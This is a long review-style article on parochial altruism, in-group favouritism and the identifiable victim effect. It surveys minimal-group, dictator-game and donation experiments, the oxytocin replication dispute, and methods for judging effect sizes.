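# Parochial altruism, scope insensitivity and the limits of human concern

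## What breadth of concern means and how it is measured

Breadth of concern is how many beings an agent will make sacrifices to help, and how distant those beings can be. Human concern is usually narrow, and researchers have named several kinds of narrowness. Parochial altruism means making sacrifices to help one's own group while being hostile to outsiders. Scope insensitivity means valuing a benefit almost the same however many individuals it reaches. Psychologists, economists and philosophers disagree about how strong these patterns are, where they come from and whether people ought to overcome them.

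Humans have no trouble thinking about distant people. They write histories of vanished cities, argue about sea levels in the next century and count deaths in the millions. Yet they give most of their help to a few people close to them. In the United States, 59 million people look after adult relatives, neighbours and other loved ones, according to *Economic Value of Family Caregiving Reaches $1 Trillion Dollars Annually* (2026) by AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans. AARP values their 49.5 billion hours a year at $1.01 trillion. Gifts to organisations that work in international affairs came to $33.02 billion in 2025, about 5% of all American charitable giving, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026).

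The ratio is roughly thirty to one, but the comparison is crude. AARP has an interest in a high figure. Giving USA sorts gifts by the type of organisation that receives them, so a church's work abroad is counted under religion, and neither source counts taxes spent on foreign aid. Part of the gap also reflects opportunity rather than concern, since it is easier to care for one's own father than for a stranger on another continent. Correcting for these problems would shrink the gap but hardly close it.

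### Three questions about concern

Breadth of concern is partly a matter of who counts. The philosopher Peter Singer described a moral circle, a boundary between beings that deserve moral consideration and beings that do not. *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) describes how psychologists first adopted this in-or-out picture and later doubted that it fitted. Few people think a stranger abroad counts for nothing, but people differ over how much the stranger counts compared with a brother, a neighbour or themselves.

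People may also be more willing to help a specific, identified victim than a group they know only by description, a tendency psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. For example, an appeal with one child's name and photograph might raise more money than one that cites a number of children, even though donors are strangers to all of them.

Concern may also depend on how many individuals need help. As that number rises, concern might grow in proportion, grow a little, or stay flat. It might even fall, which researchers call compassion fade.

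These questions can have different answers, though writers often conflate them because each can lead to the complaint that people help too few others and favour those near them. Someone who would split a sum equally between a compatriot and a foreigner shows no favouritism between the two, but may still offer the same donation for ten foreigners as for ten thousand. Evidence that people favour their own group therefore doesn't show how they respond to the number of people who need help.

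### A notation for weight and number

A simple expression helps to keep the questions apart. It is bookkeeping, not a law that any study has established:

concern = w × n^b

Here w is the weight a person gives to the welfare of someone in a particular relation to them, where the weight on their own welfare is 1. n is the number of people in need, and b describes how concern scales with n. If b = 1, concern is proportional to n, so twice as many people matter twice as much, and if b = 0, the number of people makes no difference.

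If a person gives a family member a weight of 1 and a stranger a weight of 0.3, their concern for 1,000 strangers depends almost entirely on b.

| b | One family member | One stranger | 1,000 strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With b at 0.1, a thousand strangers matter less than one relative. They matter equally when b is about 0.17. Raising b from 0.1 to 1 multiplies concern for the thousand by about 500, while doubling w only doubles it. So when many people are involved, a modest failure to scale concern with their number can outweigh a good deal of fairness between individuals.

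The identifiable victim effect is represented as a rise in w when a stranger is given a name and a face. Comparing giving to one named child with giving to a large anonymous group is therefore hard to interpret, because both the description and the number of people differ, and either could explain a difference in giving. A test has to vary them separately to distinguish their effects.

### Measuring the weight given to others

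Economists traditionally measure generosity with the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides alone how to divide money or points. The recipient can do nothing in return, so a purely selfish dictator keeps everything. *Taking games* (Flage, 2025) cites a meta-analysis by Engel (2011) that statistically pooled many studies. In it, 64% of dictators gave something, and the average gift was 28.3% of the money.

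That figure may not reflect a stable attitude to strangers, because giving varies with how the choice is set up. Flage pooled 39 experiments on a variant in which the recipient starts with the money and the dictator may take it. Dictators left recipients about 35.5% in this version, against 27.5% in the giving version, although the possible final divisions were the same. This may be because taking feels worse than failing to give, or because people tend to leave things as they find them. The available options also matter. Engel reported that adding an option to take some of the recipient's money had no significant effect. According to *Dictator games*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, Zhang and Ortmann (2014) checked Engel's work and found that the option did have a significant effect, but that the other results were robust. Flage adds that the option lowers giving.

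In a dictator game, the player divides money between themselves and someone else. To compare how participants treat two other people, researchers ask them to divide money between those two and keep none. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) used this method in a survey of about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Interviewers asked each respondent to imagine dividing $1,000, or its local equivalent, between a random stranger from the same country and a member of an in-group (people the respondent counts as their own). The in-group member might be a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. Another question asked them to divide the money between a compatriot and a person from anywhere in the world. Interviewers told respondents to assume that both recipients had the same standard of living, which removes need as a reason for an unequal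 split.

The arithmetic behind the measure is short. Suppose each extra dollar does a recipient less good than the one before, in the particular way that a logarithm describes. Then the best share for the in-group member is

share = w(in-group) / (w(in-group) + w(stranger))

On average, the nearer person received about 63% of the money. Under the formula, this means a stranger has a little under 0.6 of the weight of an in-group member. This ratio does not measure how much respondents care about either person. Someone who loves everybody would split the money equally, as would someone who is indifferent to everybody but prefers equal shares. Cappelen and colleagues state explicitly that they measure moral universalism, the degree to which altruism is the same whatever the recipient's group or relationship, and not the overall level of altruism.

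Measuring the level of concern for others requires a comparison with concern for oneself. Psychologists estimate it with the welfare trade-off ratio, the most a person will give up per unit of benefit to someone else. A person with a ratio of 0.5 would give up $5, but not $6, so that someone else could have $10. Curry, San Miguel and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Kindness*, asked 6,601 Americans to make a series of choices, such as between $11.77 for themselves and $13.07 for a named relative. Choosing the money for the relative implies a ratio of at least 0.9. The average ratios were 1.08 for a family member, 0.94 for a friend, 0.86 for a colleague and 0.73 for a stranger.

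These are the closest the literature comes to direct estimates of w, and they look high. All the choices were hypothetical, which Curry and colleagues acknowledge may exaggerate kindness. Answers also clustered at the bottom and top of the scale as well as in between, a pattern not visible in the averages. Curry and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 3,864 online workers that found a median of 1.07 for parents, close to their own figure for family, but only 0.27 for strangers. In a study of American students, the ratio for strangers was 0.26 when the stranger's need was low and 0.60 when it was high.

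With the player's own weight set at 1, applying the logarithmic formula to the dictator game gives a stranger a weight of 0.38 when the player gives and 0.55 when the player takes. The formula is only a rough guide here, because it implies that everyone gives something, and about a third of dictators give nothing. Across samples and methods, a stranger's weight ranges from about a quarter to about three quarters. Strangers rank below family in both of the surveys that compared relationships, and this order is much more reliable than any single value.

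Some researchers treat the decline as a continuous curve, which they call social discounting. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, a study of people who had helped others to an extraordinary degree, uses the form

v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

*Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* defines N as social distance, from 1 for a spouse or child to 100 for a stranger. The amount a person would forgo for someone at that distance is v, the undiscounted amount is V₀, and k sets how steeply generosity falls with distance. With an invented k of 0.05, a person would forgo 95% of V₀ for a spouse and 17% for a stranger. The extraordinary altruists valued the welfare of socially distant people more than the comparison group did.

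### Measuring the response to numbers

These tasks do not usually vary the number of people who would benefit, so they give no estimate of b. To estimate it, researchers tell one group of participants that a programme will help some number of individuals and tell another group a larger number. They then compare the groups' donations or willingness to pay, which is the most a person says they would pay for a stated good. The best-known case concerns birds that drown in oil ponds. If people offer $40 to help a hundred animals and $50 to help a thousand, b is the logarithm of 50/40 divided by the logarithm of 1,000/100, or about 0.1.

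A low value of b in such a study can have causes other than insensitivity to numbers. Budgets are limited, and almost nobody who would pay $40 for a hundred animals can pay $40 million for a hundred million. Some participants may also treat the question as a request for a reasonable contribution to a good cause.

Real donations also avoid the problem that people may promise more than they would give. Flage found that people take less from recipients when the payoffs are imaginary. This affects estimates of how much people give more than it affects comparisons between gifts. If imaginary money inflates giving to one child and to eight children by the same proportion, the ratio between them stays the same. Cappelen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which in-group favouritism in cooperation was equally large with real and hypothetical stakes. They also cite American evidence that people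 who divide imaginary money more evenly give less to local organisations and more to national or international ones. That evidence is more reassuring about their survey than about hypothetical questions in general.

### Judging the size and reliability of an effect

Studies report results in dollars, percentages and seven-point scales. To compare them, researchers use Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary around their average. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Flage found a gap of 8 percentage points between taking and giving, with a d of 0.26, which implies a standard deviation of about 30 points among individual dictators. If their choices followed a bell curve, a random player from the taking version would leave the recipient more than a random player from the giving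 version about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Cohen's d measures the size of an effect, not how certain the estimate is. A small study can produce a large d by chance, and such results are misleading because of publication bias, the preference of journal editors and authors for positive results. If twenty laboratories test an effect that does not exist, one of them will probably get a "significant" result by chance, and if only that result is published, readers will think the effect is real. Even when an effect is real, small studies reach significance mainly when they overestimate it, so the published average is too high. A meta-analysis that pools only published studies will have the same error, although researchers can look for warning signs, such as small studies that report much bigger effects than large ones.

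Preregistered replication is the best remedy. Researchers repeat an earlier study, usually with many more participants, after filing their hypothesis and planned analysis in a public registry. This prevents them from searching the data for whichever comparison worked, and makes a null result harder to hide. Preregistration also helps new research. Cappelen and colleagues filed their predictions before they had access to their survey data, so readers can see that they expected city dwellers to be more universalist, although no such link appeared across the whole sample.

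A large preregistered replication that finds no effect should usually count for more than a small original study that found a large one. It does not prove that the effect never existed, since the participants or materials may differ in ways that matter.

### Representing, judging and acting

Helping someone who is suffering takes three steps. A person has to represent the suffering, which means grasping that it exists and what it is like. They then have to judge that it matters and give something up to relieve it. Each step can occur without the next. A skilled torturer represents pain very well but does not treat it as a reason to stop, and a reader of the news may sincerely judge that a distant famine is terrible and do nothing about it. Intelligence most obviously helps with the first step, so anyone who claims that intelligence and care grow together has to explain why the other two should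 follow.

Questionnaires mostly measure judgement. On the Moral Expansiveness Scale, people indicate how much moral concern they give to entities ranging from relatives to animals and plants. *Moral expansiveness* (2016) links higher scores to volunteering and to a stated willingness to put humanitarian and environmental concerns above self-interest, or even to die to save others. Volunteers give up time, but respondents give up nothing by saying in a survey that they would die for an out-group, meaning people they do not count as their own.

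Many people who put their own family or group first are following their moral views. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Makes a ‘Good Samaritan’ Good?* describes experiments in which a helper could assist either a stranger or a family member but not both. Participants judged helpers who chose the stranger to be less moral and less trustworthy. When Cappelen and colleagues asked half of their respondents what division would be morally right, the in-group's share fell by only 0.6 percentage points.

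That result concerns a division between two other people, in which the respondent had nothing to lose. Among the common tools, only real donations and dictator games played with real money cost participants money when they are generous.

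## Favouring one's own group

In-group favouritism means treating members of one's own group better than outsiders, with or without hostility to the outsiders. Its cause is hard to isolate in families, nations and churches, because their members have lived together, depend on one another and in some cases have old quarrels with neighbouring groups. Any of these could be the reason they favour each other. In the late 1960s psychologists began to study how much favouritism remains without these factors, by putting people into groups that had no past and no purpose.

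In 1969, Jaap Rabbie and Murray Horwitz ran an early test of whether a group label alone makes people favour their own group, as Brown (2011) recounts in *Prejudice*. They randomly divided Dutch schoolchildren into a green group and a blue group. Some of the children learned that a coin toss would decide which group received new transistor radios, and they rated members of their own group more favourably. Children who shared only a colour did not seem to, so Rabbie and Horwitz concluded that a label was not enough. They withdrew this conclusion after a follow-up with more children in the label-only condition found some favouritism there too.

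### Tajfel's minimal groups

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, designed the best-known experiments testing whether group membership alone causes favouritism. They used what psychologists call minimal groups, which are formed on an arbitrary or trivial basis. Tajfel described the experiments for general readers in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, published in Scientific American in 1970. *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), written with Michael Billig, R. P. Bundy and Claude Flament, gave a full account.

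The participants were boys of 14 and 15. In one experiment they guessed how many dots they had seen on a screen, and the researchers told each boy that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator". Age of the Sage's *Minimal Group Paradigm Studies* summarises another, in which 48 boys looked at six pairs of unlabelled abstract paintings, each pair with one by Paul Klee and one by Wassily Kandinsky, and said which they preferred. The researchers then told each boy that he belonged to the Klee group or the Kandinsky group, but they had assigned the boys at random. The boys went to school together, but each learned only his own group, so none could know whether his friends were in it.

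Each boy then worked alone through a booklet, dividing money between two other boys whom he knew only by a code number and a group. He could never give money to himself. Every page showed a matrix, two rows of numbers from which he had to choose one column. In one of the matrices that Brown reproduces, a boy from the Kandinsky group had 13 columns to choose from, including these:

| Choice | Kandinsky member (in-group) | Klee member (out-group) | In-group's lead | Total |
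|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most for the in-group | 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 |
| Equal payments | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| Narrow lead | 12 | 11 | +1 | 23 |
| Largest lead | 7 | 1 | +6 | 8 |

A boy who wanted his fellow member to have as much as possible would choose 19 for him and 25 for the outsider, even though the outsider would get more. If he wanted his group to win by as much as possible, he would choose 7 and 1, which gives the fellow member 12 fewer points. The average choice of the Kandinsky boys lay between 13/13 and 12/11. They gave up 6 or 7 points that their own member could have had, and got equality or a very small lead in return.

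Another matrix had a fixed total of 23 points, so each point given to one boy left one fewer for the other. More than 70% of the boys favoured their own group, and the average choice lay between 14/9 and 13/10, which gave the in-group member about 59% of the points. The boys had received their group labels only minutes earlier, but this share was close to the 63% that real in-groups received in the 60-country survey by Cappelen and colleagues. However, the participants and tasks were too different for a strict comparison.

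Tajfel and his colleagues concluded that the boys cared most about the gap between the groups. The averages allow another interpretation, because an average choice near equality can come from many slightly competitive people or from a few very competitive people among others who are simply fair. Blank (2003), in *Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, developed a way to distinguish the two cases.

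Researchers show each matrix twice, with the groups' rows swapped, and his method compares the two choices. When the in-group member has the row that runs from 1 to 25, his highest payment and largest lead are at the same end of the matrix. When he has the row from 7 to 19, they are at opposite ends. Suppose a participant goes 10 steps out of 12 towards the high-paying end in the first version and 3 steps in the second. The difference of 7 measures how strongly the wish for a lead pulls that person away from the highest payment.

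Blank calculated such scores for 32 participants. About half of them mainly tried to be fair, and seven mainly tried to maximise the in-group's lead. Another six or so seemed to minimise the two recipients' combined total, which is hard to explain. Random choices also look fair under this method, so the number of fair participants is probably too high. The sample is small, but Blank describes the pattern as fairly typical, with many people dividing the money equally and a sizeable minority wanting their side to win.

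Critics also suspected that the boys were only doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, since talking about groups and then asking people to divide money between them gives a hint. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, replied that very few participants guessed the hypothesis and that those who did sometimes acted against it. They added that the hint could equally have prompted equal shares, or an agreement to get as much as possible out of the experimenters. If a hint so easily produces competition, that needs explaining. The reply is fair, but the boys may still have been following a social norm about how groups behave rather than acting out of attachment to their group.

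Another objection was that people who share a taste in paintings may favour each other because they are alike. Billig and Tajfel tested this in 1973 by telling participants that their groups were assigned at random. Participants still favoured their own group, and random labels had more influence than similarity without labels.

The basic result has held up well. Brown counted more than 20 replications in several countries. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, in *Minimal Group Effect*, judge it relatively reliable, though most participants have been middle-class university students from rich countries. They cite a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found varying degrees of favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, and an earlier study in which Americans showed more favouritism than Japanese participants. Researchers have also formed minimal groups of AI agents. The effect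 grows when people feel they chose their group or share its fate, and when the experimenter has reminded them of loyalty or competition. It shrinks after reminders of equality.

### Identity or expected returns

Tajfel and Turner explained these results with social identity theory. People want to think well of themselves, and their self-image depends partly on the groups they belong to. They judge a group by comparing it with others, so they can feel better about themselves when their own group does better. In the minimal group experiments, money is the only thing to compare, so participants use it to put their group ahead. This would explain why somebody might prefer 7 and 1 to 19 and 25.

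Tajfel and Turner supported the theory with an experiment in which children divided payments between their own group and another. The children discriminated more, and were less fair, when the other group's performance was relevant to a comparison with their own. In another experiment, participants who had been given a group label a few minutes earlier divided money between themselves and someone else. They kept relatively less when the other person was in their group, even though this went against their self-interest.

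The theory has more trouble explaining low-status groups, whose members sometimes think better of the dominant group than of their own. Tajfel and Turner answered that people accept a low position when they see the ranking as legitimate and cannot imagine an alternative. This is plausible, and they pointed to minorities that had begun to reject such rankings. But it makes the theory harder to refute, because favouritism towards either group is consistent with it unless researchers establish beforehand how people see the ranking.

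Rabbie proposed a more practical explanation, which *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* reviews. No boy could pay himself, but each received whatever the others gave him. If the members of each group favour one another, each can expect to gain from his own group's help. A participant who gives more to his group may therefore be following an unspoken arrangement in the hope that the others will too.

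The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues developed this idea into the theory of bounded generalised reciprocity. The reciprocity is "generalised" because the return may come from someone other than the person helped, and "bounded" because people expect it only inside the group. On this view, people treat a group as a system of mutual help. A member who refuses to help loses their good reputation and, with it, the help of others. Helping an outsider brings no return within the system, so people have less reason to do it, even if they do not dislike outsiders.

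If this is right, favouritism should disappear when people can expect nothing from fellow members. In *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, Karp, Jin and colleagues (1993) told some participants that they would receive a fixed payment whatever the others decided, and these participants did not favour their own group. Expectations about others' behaviour also matter. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* cites work by Locksley and colleagues in which discrimination fell when participants learned that neither group was discriminating against the other.

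A sharper test varies whether the recipient in a dictator game knows the dictator's group. Suppose the dictator learns that the recipient belongs to the same group. Under common knowledge, the recipient also knows the dictator's group, and each is aware that the other knows. Under unilateral knowledge, the recipient does not know the dictator's group. The dictator's identity is the same in both cases, so social identity theory gives no obvious reason for favouritism to disappear under unilateral knowledge. Concern for reputation does, because a recipient who does not know that the dictator is a fellow member cannot think worse of the dictator for letting the group down. In *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?*, Yamagishi and Mifune (2008) made this comparison using minimal groups. Dictators favoured their own group under common knowledge but not under unilateral knowledge.

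The largest synthesis of this research is *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), a meta-analysis of 212 effect sizes. People cooperated more with in-group members than with out-group members (Cohen's d = 0.32). If cooperation follows a bell curve, a random choice involving an in-group member would be more cooperative than one involving an outsider about 59% of the time.

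Favouritism was weaker in games where one person's outcome does not depend on what the other does, such as the dictator game (d = 0.19), than in social dilemmas (d = 0.42), where everyone gains if all cooperate but each does better by holding back. It was also stronger when group membership was common knowledge than when only one player knew it. Both differences fit Yamagishi's theory. The 0.19 in dictator games does not measure attachment to the group alone, because some of those dictators knew that the recipient could identify them as a fellow member.

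Reciprocity explains less well why some participants choose 7 points for their own group's member and 1 for the outsider. If group members are supposed to look after one another, they should all prefer the option that gives their own member 19, even though the outsider gets 25. Giving a fellow member 12 points fewer in order to beat an outsider is unlikely to earn a good reputation, unless the group values winning more than money. Social identity theory explains this choice much better. The most reasonable reading is that expected returns account for much ordinary favouritism, while a smaller number of people also care about their group's standing for its own sake.

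### Helping insiders and harming outsiders

People can favour insiders without bearing outsiders any ill will. In the matrix with a fixed total, giving the insider more means giving the outsider less, so a choice of 14 and 9 could come from affection for one boy or dislike of the other. Parochial altruism requires both motives, and Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles have modelled how the two could evolve together, but this does not show that they always appear together in people. To test whether they do, researchers need games in which helping the in-group and harming the out-group are separate options.

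In a game that Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv introduced in 2008, players can keep their money, put it into a pool that helps their own group, or put it into a second pool that helps their group equally but also takes money from the other group. Because both pools help the in-group by the same amount, only a player who wants the outsiders to lose has a reason to choose the second. However, the game has no option that helps both groups, so players who would like to help both can't be distinguished from those who favour their own.

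A later game by Aaldering and Böhm adds that option. Grigoryan, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup*, used it to study groups based on moral beliefs. Two groups of four play against each other, and every player divides 10 units among four uses. Each unit has these effects:

| Use of one unit | The player | Each other in-group member | Each out-group member |
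|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Help the in-group | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Help the in-group and harm the out-group | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Help both groups | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

A unit that helps both groups creates 3.2 units in total, compared with 2 for a unit that helps only the in-group. If all eight players helped everyone, each would end with 32 units. If they all helped only their own group, each would end with 20. If they all chose the harmful pool, each would gain 20 from their own group and lose 10 to the other, ending with 10, the same as if they had all kept their money.

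Grigoryan and colleagues tested whether disagreement about right and wrong turns favouritism into hostility. Earlier experiments with real groups suggested that it does. Weisel and Böhm found that supporters of German political parties were more willing to harm the other side when the groups differed in morality, and Parker and Janoff-Bulman found more negative feelings between opponents over abortion than between fans of different sports clubs. But political opponents also have a history of conflict, and each side may be trying to change the law at the other's expense. Grigoryan and colleagues removed that history by creating new groups. They told some participants that members of their group judged right and wrong by similar criteria and that the other group used different ones. They told other participants that the groups differed in their taste in art.

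Their pilot study of 129 participants found no significant difference. In the next experiment, with 396 participants, the moral groups kept less for themselves than the art groups did, gave more to their own side (d = 0.45) and to everyone (d = 0.25), and harmed the other side less (d = −0.29). However, only participants in the moral groups had filled in a questionnaire about morality beforehand, which may have made them more generous.

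The last experiment, with 350 people in Britain, corrected this by giving everyone the questionnaire. It also replaced lottery tickets with the chance of a cash bonus. The differences between the two kinds of group were no longer significant. On average, participants divided their 10 units as follows:

| Use | Groups based on morality | Groups based on taste in art |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 2.04 | 2.29 |
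| Help the in-group | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| Help the in-group and harm the out-group | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Help both groups | 4.17 | 3.52 |

Participants in both conditions gave the most to the pool that helped everyone, and about three times as much to the pool that helped only their own side as to the one that also hurt the other side. Even the single unit they gave to the harmful pool may overstate their hostility, because some of them may have misunderstood the game. A third of the people who completed the experiment failed a comprehension check, and although Grigoryan and colleagues excluded them, some of those who passed may still have been confused.

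When Grigoryan and colleagues pooled the three studies, the moral groups were slightly less inclined to do harm than the other groups (confidence interval −0.33 to 0.04). An increase in hostility of any practical importance is therefore unlikely, at least under these conditions. In the last experiment, however, the gap between trust in insiders and trust in outsiders was much wider in the moral groups (d = 0.76), mainly because participants trusted their own side more. Participants' expectations of their own group also predicted their contributions, while their expectations of the other group hardly did, which broadly fits Yamagishi's theory.

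These results do not show that moral disagreement is harmless, because participants knew only that the other group used "different criteria". Believing that a group kills unborn children or oppresses women is much more serious. Grigoryan and colleagues suggest that hostility requires some kind of threat. The contrast with the real political groups supports this, but the experiments did not test it directly, because no condition included a threat.

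Favouritism can do harm even without hostility. In *With malice toward none*, Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014) argue that favouritism towards in-groups probably causes more discrimination in the United States today than hostility towards out-groups does. An employer who gives interviews to the children of friends may wish nobody ill, but other applicants still lose a chance at the job.

### Third parties and nations

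Most minimal group experiments measure how people distribute benefits, but Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr (2006), in *Parochial Altruism in Humans*, studied whom people would pay to protect. Their participants came from two small societies in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Yini. One player received 10 kina, the national currency, and could share it with a second player who had nothing. A third player, who had 5 kina and no stake in the division, could then pay to punish the first, who lost 3 kina for each kina spent.

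The researchers varied which societies the divider, the recipient and the punisher came from. In one arrangement all three belonged to the same society, and in each of the others one of them was an outsider. Comparing the arrangements makes it possible to distinguish loyalty to a victim from the punisher's own society, leniency towards an offender from that society, and hostility towards a foreign offender.

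Third players punished selfish divisions much more when the victim was from their own society. Whether the offender was also from their society made little difference. The dividers, however, seem to have expected leniency from a punisher of their own society, and they shared less when they had one. This looks more like protection of insiders than hostility to outsiders, since third players were willing to punish their own people on behalf of a fellow member. Outsiders who suffered the same treatment got less protection, which is a serious disadvantage wherever people rely on bystanders to enforce fair behaviour.

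A study of two societies in one country cannot show how widespread favouritism is. In *National Parochialism Is Ubiquitous Across 42 Nations*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) tested 18,411 people with a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide how much money to pass to the other. The money is worth more to the recipient than to the giver, so both do well if both give, but each does better by keeping the money. Participants played with partners from their own country, from other countries, and of unknown nationality.

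People cooperated more with compatriots, to a similar degree across the 42 nations, regardless of how culturally distant the other country was. The 20-country study of minimal groups found more variation between societies, perhaps because almost everybody already has a nationality and knows what it is supposed to mean, whereas responses to an invented group depend more on local habits.

Romano and colleagues also compared private and public decisions, and found national favouritism in both. This is awkward for bounded generalised reciprocity, because reputation should matter more when other people are watching. Defenders of the theory can answer that people learn to treat their group well because others usually find out how they behave, and that the habit persists in private. That may well be true, but it makes the theory's predictions for any single experiment less definite.

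### The oxytocin dispute

Some researchers have looked for a biological basis of parochial altruism in oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth, breastfeeding and social bonding. Newspapers had nicknamed it the "love hormone" after experiments suggested that it made people more trusting. De Dreu, Greer and colleagues (2010), in *The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Regulates Parochial Altruism in Intergroup Conflict Among Humans*, proposed that this goodwill was directed at the in-group. In three experiments, men took either oxytocin or a placebo through a nasal spray, without knowing which, and then made decisions that affected payments to themselves, their group and a rival group.

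In the experiment that used Halevy's game, oxytocin increased contributions to the pool that helped the in-group, but not to the one that also harmed the out-group. The other experiments varied how much a rival group could hurt the participant's own. Men given oxytocin were less cooperative towards rivals when they had reason to fear them, but not when they only stood to profit. De Dreu and colleagues called this "tend and defend". Even in the original research, the hormone did not produce hostility for its own sake. A 2011 paper from the same group, *Oxytocin Promotes Human Ethnocentrism*, went further. It reported that oxytocin increased favouritism towards Dutch people over Germans and Arabs, with weaker and less consistent evidence that it lowered opinions of the outsiders.

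Later experiments on oxytocin produced conflicting results. Israel, Weisel and colleagues (2012) gave participants a choice between helping their own group and helping a larger collective that included another group, and reported that oxytocin increased both kinds of help. Zhang, Gross and colleagues (2019) reported that it helped groups coordinate attacks on rivals, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that it encouraged only defence. Differences between the games might explain these results, but chance is at least as good an explanation, because small studies tend to produce statistically significant effects in different directions.

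There are good reasons to suspect that the positive findings on oxytocin are due to chance. Walum, Waldman and Young (2016) estimated that the average study of nasal oxytocin in healthy people had a statistical power of about 16%, so it would detect a real effect of the expected size only about one time in six. Positive results from studies with so little power are unreliable. Lane, Luminet and colleagues (2016) pooled the oxytocin experiments from their own laboratory, including those they had been unable to publish, and found that the combined effect was not reliably different from zero.

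The best replication tested whether oxytocin increases trust, the finding on which much of the later work built. Declerck, Boone and colleagues (2020) registered their plan in advance, tested 677 participants, many times more than the original experiment, and found that oxytocin did not increase trust overall. This does not refute the claim that oxytocin causes parochial altruism, which rests on different games, but it removes much of the prior reason to believe it. The few studies that test that claim directly are too small and conflicting to establish it, though the behavioural evidence for in-group favouritism does not depend on the hormone.

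## One identified victim against many unidentified ones

In a 1968 essay on the value of preventing a death, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted identified lives with statistical ones. An identified life belongs to a particular person in danger, such as a miner trapped underground. A statistical life is one fewer death among many people, such as the drivers who will use a safer junction next year, and nobody can say whose life it will be. Schelling wrote that the death of an identifiable person evokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe, responsibility and religion", and that most of this feeling disappears when the death is statistical.

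Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, give the example of Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent more than $700,000 for her rescue. Small and Loewenstein estimate that the same money could have saved hundreds of children if it had been spent on preventive health care.

Writers chose this case because the response was so unusual. Many other children with names and faces were in danger that year, and strangers sent them nothing. A proper test needs two appeals that differ only in whether the victim is identified. This is hard to arrange because a name also reveals a child's sex and often their nationality, and a photograph shows their age and looks. Donors may respond to any of these.

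### A victim already chosen

Small and Loewenstein solved this problem by identifying the victim without saying anything about them. They gave students at Carnegie Mellon University $10 each in tokens, then had them draw cards to decide which half would keep the money and which half would lose it. Each keeper could share their $10 with one loser, known only by a number. Some keepers drew the loser's number before they decided how much to give, and others drew it afterwards.

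Keepers gave an average of $3.42 when they had already drawn the number and $2.12 when they had not (Cohen's d of about 0.6). Nearly the same proportion gave nothing in each condition. The difference came from generous players. In the first condition, 46% gave at least half of the money, compared with only 19% in the second.

For a more realistic test, the researchers paid 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh $5 to complete a survey, then invited them to donate some of it to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes. Everyone read about the same four families on a waiting list. One version of the letter said the charity had already chosen the family who would get the house, and the other said it would choose later. Neither version identified the family. People gave an average of $2.93 when the family had already been chosen and $2.33 when it had not (d of about 0.26).

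Neither result is secure. The second was barely statistically significant. In the first, the researchers assigned students to conditions by session but analysed them as if they had assigned each one individually, so anything peculiar to a session could have distorted the comparison. The design is still unusually clean, because donors in both conditions knew the same facts about the same number of people.

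### Rokia and the famine figures

The most famous experiment on the effect, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), used a much stronger contrast. The researchers paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania five one-dollar bills each for a survey about technology, then handed them an appeal from Save the Children. Some saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and read that she faced severe hunger or even starvation. Others read figures about food shortages, including three million children affected in Malawi and 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed immediate help. Participants sealed whatever they wanted to give in an envelope.

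Half of the participants first read a short lesson. It explained that people usually react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics, and gave the rescue of Jessica McClure as an example. The average donations were:

| Appeal | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Famine statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

Without the lesson, people gave more than twice as much to Rokia as to the millions of unidentified victims. The lesson removed almost all of this gap, but only because people gave less to Rokia, and they did not give significantly more to the others. Small and colleagues concluded that insight seemed to make people more callous in this situation.

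The researchers then considered whether participants had taken "people react more strongly to specific victims" as a hint that they should give Rokia less. In a second experiment, half of the lessons said instead that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no significant difference, and average donations in all four conditions were between $1.00 and $1.43. Because everyone read some version of the lesson, the experiment provides no new evidence that the lesson itself reduces giving.

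The next experiment replaced the lesson with the famine statistics. Rokia received $2.38 when her story appeared alone and $1.43 when the statistics accompanied it, not much more than the $1.14 that people gave in response to the statistics alone. In the last experiment, before reading the appeal, participants either solved arithmetic problems or answered questions about their feelings, such as what they felt when they heard the word "baby". Those who had done arithmetic gave Rokia $1.19, and those who had thought about feelings gave her $2.34. Donations in response to the statistics were about $1.50 in both groups.

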